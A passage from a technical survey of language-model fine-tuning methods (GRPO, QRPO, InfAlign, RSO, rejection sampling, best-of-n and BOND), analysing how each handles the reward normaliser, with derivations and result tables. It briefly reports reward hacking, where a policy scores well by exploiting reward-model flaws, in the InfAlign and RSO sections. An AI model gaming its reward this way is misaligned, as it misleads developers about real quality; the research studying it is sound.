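The table gives accuracy on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The on-policy baseline generated new answers before every update. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates using the probability of the whole response instead of the probabilities of individual tokens.

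| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 17.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| 7B, GSPO | 15.5% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 7B, on-policy | 18.7% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| 7B, mean reward, β = 0.005 | 19.7% | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| 7B, mean reward, β = 0.01 | 17.6% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| 7B, mean reward, β = 0.02 | 22.5% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| 30B, GRPO | 36.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| 30B, GSPO | 53.3% | 34.6% | 44.0% |
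| 30B, mean reward, β = 0.01 | 50.0% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| 30B, mean reward, β = 0.1 | 50.8% | 37.2% | 44.0% |

The mean-reward loss clearly beat GRPO on both models but only matched GSPO on the larger one. On the smaller one, its accuracy ranged from one point below the on-policy baseline to one point above, with no consistent effect of β. It was about 4.5 times as fast per token, because generating answers in large batches is much more efficient. Its main advantage is that it can train on older data without losing accuracy and without GRPO's clipping.

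The variant with the estimated normaliser was highly unstable and sometimes collapsed, even with a much larger β. Xu and colleagues recorded the largest falls in response probability during each round. These falls were smaller with the mean reward and grew as accuracy improved, as their theory predicts.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. The Lambert W solution describes a round trained to convergence, but each round used each answer in only one update, so training stopped well before that point. At that stage, the log-ratios are still small and the update resembles an ordinary policy gradient with r̄ as the baseline.

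This suggests another explanation for the collapse. At the policy's low temperature, even an exact soft value would make OAPL weight incorrect answers far more heavily than correct ones. Suppose half of the 16 answers are correct and β is 0.01. The mean reward gives correct answers a weight of +1.07 and incorrect ones −1.07, while the estimated normaliser gives them +0.008 and −1.99.

More samples might therefore not fix the estimated normaliser unless each training round were also longer. Xu and colleagues simulated the effect of more samples on the targets but did not train a model with more than 16 responses per prompt. They also did not compare the mean reward with the group loss that cancels Z(x). That comparison would isolate the extra term KL(π_ref‖π)² and show whether this hidden penalty makes training stable.

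## Can the reward be transformed so that the normaliser is known?

The normaliser depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. If a transformation gives those rewards the same known distribution on every prompt, Z(x) becomes a constant that we can calculate analytically. Matrenok and colleagues use this idea in Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which replaces each reward with its rank among reference responses to the same prompt. QRPO's constant is exact, while SPPO's only approximates log Z(x). But the transformed rewards also define a new target policy, and when the original rewards are 0 and 1, that policy is hardly better than the reference policy on the hard prompt.

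### From rewards to quantiles

The quantile reward of a response is the probability that a random reference response scores no higher:

q(x,y) = probability that r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y), with y′ drawn from π_ref.

A response that scores higher than 80% of reference responses has a quantile of 0.8, whether the original rewards range from 0 to 1 or from −50 to 3.

Suppose the rewards are continuous, so that no two responses tie. A reference response then has a quantile of at most 0.8 exactly when it is among the lowest-scoring 80%, which happens with probability 0.8. The same holds for any other number between 0 and 1, so the quantiles are uniformly distributed on that interval. Averaging exp(q/β) over a uniform distribution gives

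Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and the soft value is 0.77 on every prompt. This value of Z is also the upper limit found earlier for IPO's normaliser, a limit that applies when the responses form a strict order.

The loss is pointwise regression with the constant filled in:

(q(x,y) − β log Z − β ℓ(y))².

Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1 from Z in their code, so β log Z becomes 1 + β log β. At β = 0.1, this changes log Z by less than 0.0001.

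Before training, the method samples n reference responses to each prompt, scores them and stores the rewards. It estimates a training response's quantile as the fraction of the prompt's stored rewards that are less than or equal to the response's own reward. Training needs only one response per prompt, which can come from any source.

A response gains probability if its reward quantile exceeds the soft value, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. If the training data come from the reference policy, the top 23%, 5% and 1% of responses exceed these thresholds. When both responses in a pair are above the threshold, QRPO raises the probability of both, whereas DPO can only widen the gap between them.

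Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a dataset where the average quantile was 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. At β = 0.1, training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, it made both less likely, as expected from the thresholds.

### The same tilt on every prompt

QRPO's tilted policy is π_ref(y|x) exp(q/β)/Z. At β = 0.1, the best responses are 10 times as likely as under the reference, and the worst are about 2,200 times less likely. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.3 nats on every prompt with continuous rewards. With the original rewards of the running example, the divergence ranges from 0.11 to 5.7 nats. With normally distributed rewards, it is 12.5 nats for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 50 nats for a standard deviation of 1.

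For small β, the divergence is close to log(1/β) − 1, so the developer sets it by choosing β. The same β also gives the same divergence for a chat reward and a coding reward, which removes one common reason to retune β.

Discarding the scale makes sense when it carries little information, for example when a few extreme scores are mistakes by the reward model. It is harmful when the size of a difference matters:

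- If all the reference rewards for a prompt lie between 0.50 and 0.51, the differences may be noise. The original rewards would barely change the policy, but quantiles stretch them over the whole interval from 0 to 1 and produce the full 1.3 nats.
- If the worst 1% of responses are dangerous and the next 1% are merely clumsy, their quantiles differ by about 0.01. The tilted policy then suppresses the two groups almost equally, however large the gap in reward.
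- If a rare response is far better than all the others, its probability still can't grow by more than a factor of about 1/β.

Quantiles also become less useful as the policy improves. Once nearly all its responses beat the reference policy's, their quantiles are all close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds, which requires new reference samples each time.

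### InfAlign's calibrated reward

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a calibrated reward that equals IPO's score against random reference responses, with a tie counting as half a win. For continuous rewards, this is the reward's quantile under the reference. A more positive argument for using ranks is that the average calibrated reward under any policy is that policy's win rate against the reference.

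The tilted policy for this reward therefore maximises win rate minus β times the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 and without ties, it wins 90% of comparisons on every prompt, and no policy within 1.3 nats of the reference can win more. A developer who cares only about win rate loses nothing by discarding the reward's original scale.

Balashankar and colleagues instead use calibration to train a model for the way its answers will be sampled. Users often sample several answers and keep the best, and an attacker may sample repeatedly until a harmful answer appears. InfAlign applies a second transformation, chosen for the sampling procedure, to the calibrated reward and then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the normaliser. Because the calibrated reward has a known distribution, the same transformation suits every prompt and reward model.

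InfAlign improved win rates under these sampling procedures by 3–8% over existing methods. With calibration alone, it matched those methods on ordinary win rate overall and did better on helpfulness and harmlessness data. Balashankar and colleagues also report less reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

### Other shapes with a known normaliser

QRPO also allows a second transformation, which makes the reward f(q). The normaliser is then the average of exp(f(t)/β) over t between 0 and 1. This one-dimensional integral is the same for every prompt, so it can be evaluated numerically once if no formula exists. The last column below shows how far each resulting tilted policy lies from the reference.

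| Reward f(q) | Normaliser | KL at β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| q | β(exp(1/β) − 1) | 1.3 |
| √q | 2β[β + (1 − β) exp(1/β)] | 0.8 |
| q² | ½√(πβ) · erfi(1/√β) | 1.9 |
| log q | β/(β + 1) | 1.5 |
| Inverse normal distribution function of q | exp(1/(2β²)) | 50 |

Here erfi is the imaginary error function, which is available in numerical software. The last row turns the quantiles into normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

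The choice of f matters less as β falls. Matrenok and colleagues prove that all smooth, strictly increasing functions that are finite at 1 and have a nonzero slope there lead to the same policy as β approaches zero, once β is scaled by that slope. They state that the KL divergence between two such policies shrinks in proportion to β. But the leading term in their formula changes sign if we swap the two functions. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so that term must be zero and the convergence must be faster than they state.

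In preliminary experiments, log q worked slightly worse than q. The paper attributes such differences to how training proceeds, since real runs don't reach the optimum. Estimating the quantile can also produce infinite values. If a response loses to every stored sample, its estimated quantile is 0 and log q is minus infinity. The inverse normal function is infinite at both 0 and 1.

### Ties

With rewards of 0 and 1, an incorrect response scores at least as high as every other incorrect response, so its quantile is 1 − p, where p is the reference success rate. A correct response has a quantile of 1. The difference is only p, so QRPO distinguishes success from failure less on harder prompts. On the hard prompt, the quantile is 1 for a correct response and 0.99 for an incorrect one.

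The result depends heavily on how we count ties. The table gives the success rate of the tilted policy at β = 0.1. For the "no ties" column, we assume that a tiny bonus for style breaks ties without ranking any incorrect response above a correct one.

| Prompt | Reference | Original reward | Quantile, no ties | Quantile with ties (QRPO) | Ties count as half (InfAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99.9995% | 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.9% |
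| Hard | 1% | 99.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 60% |
| Rare | 0.01% | 69% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

On the hard prompt, using ranks instead of the original reward lowers the target from 99.6% to 9.5%, because correct answers can become at most 10 times as likely. Counting every tie in favour of the incorrect responses lowers it further, to 1.1%. InfAlign's rule gives the same success rates as IPO's scores, and halving β recovers the original target, as it did with IPO. With QRPO's definition, recovering it would require replacing β with βp, which differs between prompts.

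A second transformation f doesn't solve this if f is smooth and has a finite slope at 1. The gap becomes f(1) − f(1 − p), which still shrinks in proportion to p on hard prompts.

Matrenok and colleagues recognise that ties change the normaliser. For rewards with fewer than about 10 possible values, they apply the counting method described earlier to exp(q/β). For rewards of 0 and 1, the exact value is

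Z(x) = (1 − p) exp((1 − p)/β) + p exp(1/β),

which is about 19,800, 20,000 and 22,000 for the easy, hard and rare prompts. The formula is correct, and the normaliser hardly varies between prompts. But on the hard and rare prompts it is stable only because nearly every response has almost the same reward. They derive this version for completeness and leave tests of it to future work.

If a developer used the continuous formula here, Z would be too small by a factor of about nine. On the hard prompt, correct responses would have a target log-ratio of 2.3 and incorrect ones 2.2, so the loss would train the model to make every response about nine times as likely. With stored data, this amounts to imitating all the responses, including the incorrect ones.

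*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses quantiles in a way that suits 0/1 rewards better. It keeps the original reward and subtracts a quantile of the group's rewards as a baseline. When successes are rare, that quantile is 0, so failures have no weight and the few successes still train the policy. When successes are common, the quantile is 1, so only failures affect training.

### How errors in the quantile enter

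When rewards are continuous, QRPO computes Z exactly, but it has to estimate the transformed reward, which is a quantile q. With n independent reference samples, the estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For a median response (q = 0.5) at β = 0.1, this gives an error in the target log-ratio of 5 nats with one sample, 1.6 with ten and 0.5 with a hundred. Estimating log Z directly would take 10^40 samples for normally distributed rewards with the same spread as before.

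Noise that averages to zero doesn't move the minimum of a squared loss. The log-mean-exp estimate is too low on average, so its errors do move the minimum. A nonlinear f would reintroduce bias, since the average of f over noisy quantiles is not f of the average quantile. The errors are also fixed before training, so they cancel only across many prompts.

Estimating the tail of the distribution takes more samples. With n reference samples, the highest estimate below 1 is 1 − 1/n. If this is below the soft value, only responses that match or beat every reference sample gain probability. At β = 0.003, the soft value is 0.983, so a response that loses to one sample can gain probability only if n is at least 58.

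Matrenok and colleagues tested the effect of n by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a set of synthetic chat questions. The reward rose steadily with n when they trained the model on its own earlier responses, but one or three references were nearly enough when they used responses from a stronger model. Most of the stronger model's responses score higher than almost everything the reference policy writes, so extra samples rarely change their estimated quantile. The model's own responses gave better results at β = 0.1, even with fairly few references, while the stronger model's responses gave better results at β = 0.003 and the highest reward overall.

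In early experiments, sampling the references at a lower temperature and with stricter top-p made their rewards less varied and the results worse. If developers also train on the reference samples, they should leave each sample out when estimating its own quantile. Otherwise the sample ties with itself, which raises the estimate by (1 − q)/n on average. With ten samples and β = 0.1, this adds 0.5 nats to the target of a median response.

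### Chat and coding results

The main experiments compare QRPO with DPO, SimPO, and REBEL, which uses a single round and a fixed reference. SimPO learns from preference pairs, like DPO, but uses a response's average log-probability per token and no reference model. Each method had a budget of 225 training runs, and results on a separate validation set determined which model to report. The chat scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the LeetCode score is the average share of tests that the model's programs pass.

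| Model and training data | Start | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

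QRPO had or tied for the highest score in every row, though its lead over the second-best method was often small. On LeetCode it beat DPO by 2.5 points. The standard deviations, 1.0 and 1.4 points, reflect only repeated sampling from the finished models, because repeating the training would have taken too much compute.

Matrenok and colleagues used 20 reference samples per LeetCode problem for QRPO. They set the reward to the share of tests passed instead of using an all-or-nothing reward, partly because the theory assumes continuous rewards and partly because the tests often include edge cases that the problem doesn't specify. With an all-or-nothing reward, failing one such case would give a program that passes 99% of the tests a reward of 0. Ties are still likely, because a program that crashes fails every test. If 60% of the programs for a problem pass no tests, each of them has a quantile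 of 0.6, and the formula for Z is wrong because it assumes that quantiles are uniformly distributed.

In the chat experiments, QRPO's settings were far from those of a careful regression. It used one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one sample, the estimated quantile is 1 if the response matches or beats the sample and 0 otherwise. The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003, which sets the target log-ratio at +8 for a winning response and about −3,300 for a losing one. No training run gets near −3,300, so the loss keeps lowering the probability of losing responses.

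Matrenok and colleagues call this regime aggressive. Most training responses lose probability, and how the model generalises determines which responses gain it, as with DPO. Models trained this way improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply, so an exact normaliser doesn't prevent uncontrolled drift when β is very small. Matrenok and colleagues recommend larger values of β and several rounds for models that must handle many tasks.

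They also looked for length bias, the tendency of trained models to favour longer answers. In the best Llama models on Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implicit rewards after DPO and SimPO, but QRPO and REBEL showed little of this trend. They conjecture that turning scores into preferences discards the reward model's built-in correction for length. This explains REBEL's result better than QRPO's, because with one reference sample QRPO's rewards were also just wins and losses. On UltraFeedback, however, the QRPO-trained Llama model's win rate fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length adjustment, which suggests that its answers were considerably longer than those it was compared with.

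These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of knowing Z. REBEL used the original rewards and QRPO used quantiles, so the transformation itself may explain part of the difference. Training REBEL on quantile rewards would separate the two effects, since REBEL would then have the same target as QRPO but still cancel the normaliser.

### Use in the Apertus models

The largest models trained with QRPO in this report are the Apertus models, a fully open family from Swiss universities with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) describe using QRPO for the final stage of training, with rewards from a reward model or a language model judge. They sampled ten reference responses per prompt and used them both for training and for estimating quantiles. As printed, their quantile formula also compares each of these responses with itself.

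An earlier technical report, also titled *Apertus* (2025), compares QRPO with DPO. The two methods performed similarly on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. This is useful evidence at a scale the original experiments didn't reach, but it isn't an independent replication, because QRPO's inventors were on the Apertus team.

The Apertus version divides β by the response's length. If the normaliser were unknown, this would stop log Z(x) from cancelling between responses. With quantile rewards, Z has a formula for every β, so each response can use the Z for its own β. The target probabilities still sum to one if length and quantile are independent under the reference policy, but not in general if longer answers tend to score higher.

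The successor models no longer use QRPO for this stage. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training them with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers and then with DPO. The switch is only weak evidence against QRPO, since much of the rest of the training changed at the same time.

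## How do rejection sampling and best-of-n work without the normaliser?

If we could sample from the tilted policy, we could train a model towards it by supervised fine-tuning on the samples, with no reward or normaliser in the loss. Rejection sampling produces such samples by filtering responses from the reference policy. It never computes Z(x), but the number of responses it requires depends on Z(x). Best-of-n draws a fixed number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the tilted policy.

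### Exact rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can earn. To produce one sample:

1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β).
3. If it fails this test, discard it and draw again.

The probability of drawing and accepting a particular response is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(r_max/β). Adding this up over all responses gives the acceptance rate, Z(x)/exp(r_max/β). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the distribution of accepted responses:

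π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) = π*(y|x).

Accepted responses therefore follow the tilted policy exactly. In the running example, accepting a response is the same event as counting it as optimal in the Bayesian reading, so the acceptance rates are the probabilities given there.

| Prompt | Acceptance rate | Average draws per accepted response |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.900 | 1.1 |
| Hard | 0.0100 | 100 |
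| Rare | 0.000145 | 6,900 |

Rejection sampling needs exp(r_max/β)/Z(x) draws on average to accept one response. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of a correct response by the same factor, so the number of draws grows exponentially with the log-ratio of that response's probabilities under the tilted and reference policies.

A prompt offset raises r and r_max equally, so it has no effect, but an error in r_max does. If we set r_max to 1.5 instead of 1, the accepted responses still follow the tilted policy, but each one takes 148 times as many draws. If r_max is too low, the formula gives the highest-reward responses an acceptance probability above 1, but the sampler can only accept them with probability 1, so they appear too rarely. The true maximum of a learned reward is usually unknown, and normally distributed rewards have no maximum.

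### RSO

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, combined this filter with the losses of DPO and SLiC. Several of them had also worked on SLiC-HF. Their method, RSO, has four steps:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. A response's reward is its log-odds of beating a randomly chosen response from the starting model.
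2. Sample 64 candidates per prompt from the starting model.
3. Select eight of them by rejection sampling with β = 0.5.
4. Form four pairs, label each with the preference model, and train on the labelled pairs.

The DPO formula holds for any pair of responses to the same prompt, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they argue that a maximum-likelihood estimate of the tilted policy needs pairs sampled from that policy. But the choice of pairs affects where a finite model fits well, so it makes sense to sample them from a policy close to the tilted one.

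They tested three losses: DPO's, SLiC's hinge on raw log-probabilities, and a hinge on log-ratios. The DPO loss used a separate temperature of 0.05. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss's target is the tilted policy for β = 0.05, which is much sharper than the β = 0.5 policy behind the training pairs.

The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's output to the reference text. All three runs used the DPO loss and a policy with 770 million parameters.

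| Source of the training pairs | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Samples from the starting model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 71.9% | 41.0% |

On dialogue, most of the gain came from replacing the existing comparisons with new samples that the preference model labelled. Rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw a larger benefit when choosing the best of three summaries. They picked RSO's 48% of the time, compared with 21% for DPO on existing comparisons and 10% for the version trained on unfiltered samples.

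Using all 64 candidates in 32 pairs scored 68.8% on summaries, below the 71.9% from eight selected candidates, so the benefit came from selecting better responses rather than from having more pairs. The two losses based on log-ratios performed similarly. SLiC's original hinge loss scored highest with the reward models on summaries but lower with the language model judge, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking.

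### When every candidate fails

The true r_max is unknown, so RSO uses the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted and recalculates it after each pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the samples follow the tilted policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but 64 candidates can be far too few.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability that all 64 candidates fail is 53% on the hard prompt and 99.4% on the rare one. When they all fail, the estimated r_max is 0, so every candidate has an acceptance probability of exp(0) = 1. The algorithm accepts the first eight, which are ordinary samples from the reference policy.

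If only one of the 64 responses is correct, the first pass at β = 0.1 accepts it and almost certainly nothing else. The highest remaining reward is then 0, so the second pass fills the other seven places with failures. On average, 8% of the selected responses to the hard prompt are correct, compared with 99.6% under the tilted policy. On the rare prompt, the figures are 0.08% and 69%. No method of choosing eight responses from 64 can raise the average share of correct ones more than eightfold.

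RSO used continuous rewards, so its candidates would rarely have tied in this way. Its paired losses also tolerate the error. Supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses would suffer more, because it would train the model to imitate the failures.

### Which prompts reach the training set

In research on reasoning, "rejection sampling" usually means a simpler method. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, RAFT, which samples n responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on them. In practice, this usually means keeping the correct answers and dropping prompts that have none.

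Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, show that this is close to exact rejection sampling for a different target, the distribution of the model's own responses conditional on a correct answer. That target is the limit of the tilted policy as β goes to zero. Its normaliser is the success rate p, which cancels from the acceptance rule.

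The filter gives the right distribution of responses to each prompt but changes the mix of prompts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts of each type and the model writes eight responses to each prompt.

| Prompt type | Correct responses | Share if we keep them all | Prompts with at least one | Share if we keep one per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,200 | 98.9% | 1,000 | 92.8% |
| Hard | 80 | 1.1% | 77 | 7.2% |
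| Rare | 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.07% |

When each prompt gets a fixed number of samples, the normaliser acts as a weight on the prompt. A model with unlimited capacity and data could still learn the right distribution for every prompt, but in a real network prompts share parameters and training stops early, so the easy prompts dominate training.

Yao and colleagues call this a bias because they want to maximise the average log success rate, whose gradient gives every prompt equal weight. Keeping all correct responses from the current model multiplies each prompt's gradient by its success rate p, which gives the gradient of the average success rate instead. That is also a reasonable objective, though it provides little training signal on prompts the model usually fails.

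### Evidence from reasoning models

Few papers report the mix of prompts after filtering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the choice of prompts for rejection sampling is poorly documented. *LightReasoner* (2025) provides one measurement. Its rejection sampling baseline drew one response per problem on GSM8K and kept between 4,000 and 7,000 of the roughly 7,500 training problems, depending on the model. The weakest model therefore lost the problems it had failed, which were almost half of the set.

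*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examines the discarded responses of a 7-billion-parameter maths model. On some problems the model kept reaching the same wrong answer, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding that filtering hides. The analysis covers only problems with both correct and incorrect responses, so it leaves out problems where every attempt failed.

Xiong and colleagues tested how much the discarded failures matter for training. They sampled four responses per problem and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks. RAFT++ adds importance weights and clipping to RAFT. Reinforce is a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1, and Reinforce-Rej drops prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

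| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, nearly matched GRPO. It improved faster early on, but its outputs quickly lost variety and GRPO eventually overtook it. In further tests, most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce came from ignoring prompts on which every response failed. Reinforce lowers the probability of all the responses to such a prompt without evidence of what should replace them.

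Ignoring these prompts removes a harmful update but also a chance to learn. On the hard prompt, all four responses fail 96% of the time. Reinforce-Rej also drops the easy prompt when all four responses succeed, which happens 66% of the time, so its mix of prompts is less lopsided than RAFT's.

### Spending more samples on hard prompts

The direct remedy is to keep sampling until each prompt has the same number of correct answers. Yao and colleagues attribute this approach to Tong and colleagues (2024). Each correct answer takes about 1.1, 100 and 10,000 attempts on the three prompts, respectively.

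*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) limits compute by increasing the number of attempts in stages, from 2 to 10 to 100. If a problem moves to the next stage only when every earlier attempt has failed, this schedule solves the hard prompt 68% of the time and the rare one 1.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the resulting data alone gave marginal gains, and combining that data with multi-turn dialogues worked better.

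Yao and colleagues instead choose the number of samples for each prompt, n, to minimise noise in the gradient. Dividing a prompt's summed gradient by np gives an unbiased estimate of their objective's gradient. The variance of this estimate is at most G²/(np), where G measures the size of the gradient for correct responses. For a fixed total budget, the sum of these bounds across prompts is smallest when n is proportional to G/√p.

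If G is the same for all three prompts, the easy prompt gets 1% of the budget, the hard one 9% and the rare one 90%. To avoid spending that much on a prompt that almost never succeeds, Yao and colleagues add a penalty that reduces the budget at very low success rates. They estimate p from a set of trial responses. With eight trials, the hard prompt gets no successes, and so no further budget, 92% of the time. With 32 trials, this happens 72% of the time. As expected, they found that more trials shifted the budget towards harder problems.

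With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this allocation raised RAFT++ from 36.4% to 39.6% and GRPO from 38.1% to 40.4% on five maths benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 0.1 points for RAFT++ and 0.8 points for GRPO. Training the smaller model with RAFT++ took a quarter to half as many update steps, but this count leaves out the compute used for the trial responses.

### Best-of-n as a tilt

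Best-of-n avoids both an acceptance test and an unpredictable number of draws. Suppose rewards are continuous, and let q be a response's quantile among reference responses, as in QRPO. All n responses have quantiles of at most t with probability tⁿ, so the quantile of the best one has density n·tⁿ⁻¹. The reference quantiles are uniform, which means that best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by n·qⁿ⁻¹:

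π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((n − 1) log q(x,y)) / (1/n).

This is a tilted policy with reward log q, temperature β = 1/(n − 1) and normaliser 1/n on every prompt. The average of log q under best-of-n is −1/n, so the KL divergence from the reference is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 8 this is 1.2 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact for language models. It is accurate when n is small enough that the same response rarely appears twice. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also shows that the win rate against the reference is at most n/(n + 1).

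The 0/1 rewards of the running example produce the same discrepancy. Best-of-n succeeds if at least one response is correct, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. We break ties at random, and the table compares the results with the tilted policy for the original reward at β = 0.1.

| Prompt | Best-of-8: success rate | Best-of-8: KL (nats) | Best-of-100: success rate | Tilted policy: success rate | n that matches the tilted policy |
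|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.999999% | 0.11 | ~100% | 99.9995% | 5.3 |
| Hard | 7.7% | 0.09 | 63% | 99.6% | 538 |
| Rare | 0.08% | 0.001 | 1.0% | 69% | 11,640 |

The last column comes from comparing what happens to incorrect responses. Best-of-n multiplies their probability by (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, while the tilted policy divides it by Z(x). The two agree when

n = 1 + log Z(x) / (−log(1 − p)).

To reproduce the tilted policy, we would therefore have to use each prompt's normaliser to choose its n. A fixed n of 8 amounts to a temperature of 0.06 on the easy prompt and nearly 0.5 on the other two.

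With continuous rewards, the effective temperature also varies. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that it is approximately proportional to the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum coincide for very long responses under simplifying assumptions, but n has to grow exponentially with response length. The result therefore doesn't explain why a small n works well in practice.

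### BOND

Best-of-n generates n samples for every answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), short for best-of-n distillation, trains a model to produce similar answers with a single sample. It minimises a mixture of two divergences between the policy π and the best-of-n distribution π_n.

Fine-tuning on the best of n reference responses reduces KL(π_n‖π). Unlike filtering for correct answers, this keeps every prompt, but with n = 8 the best response to the hard prompt is still wrong 92% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, with log q as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), reduces KL(π‖π_n). It doesn't need the normaliser, for the same reason as other on-policy training. As in QRPO, q is estimated from reference samples.

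Training on KL(π_n‖π) alone tends to spread probability too widely, and training on KL(π‖π_n) alone can make outputs too similar to each other. In a summarisation test with n = 8, training on an equal mixture of the two kept both divergences low.

A large n needs many samples, so Sessa and colleagues apply a small n repeatedly. Taking the best of n responses from a best-of-n policy is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, uses n = 2 with a reference that slowly follows the policy. If each round were exact, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is enough to match the tilted policy on the hard prompt, and the rare prompt would take fourteen rounds.

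J-BOND is much cruder. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the moving reference. The policy's response gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both of the others and 0 otherwise. With 0/1 rewards, an incorrect response to the hard prompt initially gets the penalty only once in 10,000 times, because both reference responses must be correct.

On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than a standard policy gradient at four values of β. Google also used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

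### Variational best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only KL(π‖π_n). They derive a lower bound on their objective:

(n − 1) · average of log F − KL(π‖π_ref),

where F is the probability that a random reference response scores strictly lower. Before training, they estimate F from M reference samples per prompt, so n becomes a setting that can grow without further sampling. The estimate of log F is too low on average, for the same reason as log Ẑ.

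For 5,000 film-review prompts, a statistical test found no difference between reward distributions estimated from 250 and 600 samples. With only five samples, the test found a difference on just 6% of prompts, but it would miss many real differences with so few samples. The test is also insensitive to the lower tail, where log F changes fastest. In training, 32 samples gave results competitive with those from more samples.

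On the film-review task, variational best-of-n produced 50% of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence among the trained models, compared with 42% for DPO and 4% for PPO. On summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and performed about equally well at higher ones. Actual best-of-n still performed better than every model trained to imitate it.

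### Ties in best-of-n training

These methods were designed for rewards that rarely tie. Sessa and colleagues derive a correction for repeated responses, which also gives the exact result for random tie-breaking. They drop it because it made little difference in their tests, but it makes a large difference with 0/1 rewards. The table shows the target success rate on the hard prompt for n = 8. It includes the log of InfAlign's calibrated reward, which Balashankar and colleagues link to best-of-n distillation.

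| Reward | Target success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact best-of-8 | 7.7% |
| BOND without the correction | 1.1% |
| Log of the calibrated reward, with ties counting as half | 57% |
| Lower bound of variational best-of-n | 100% |

Like QRPO's quantiles, BOND's uncorrected reward barely separates correct from incorrect answers. The variational bound sets F to zero for every incorrect answer, so log F is minus infinity and the target excludes these answers. With automatically checked answers, a developer would need the exact formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which requires an estimate of p, the success rate, on each prompt.

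## How do distillation methods weight prompts with different normalisers?

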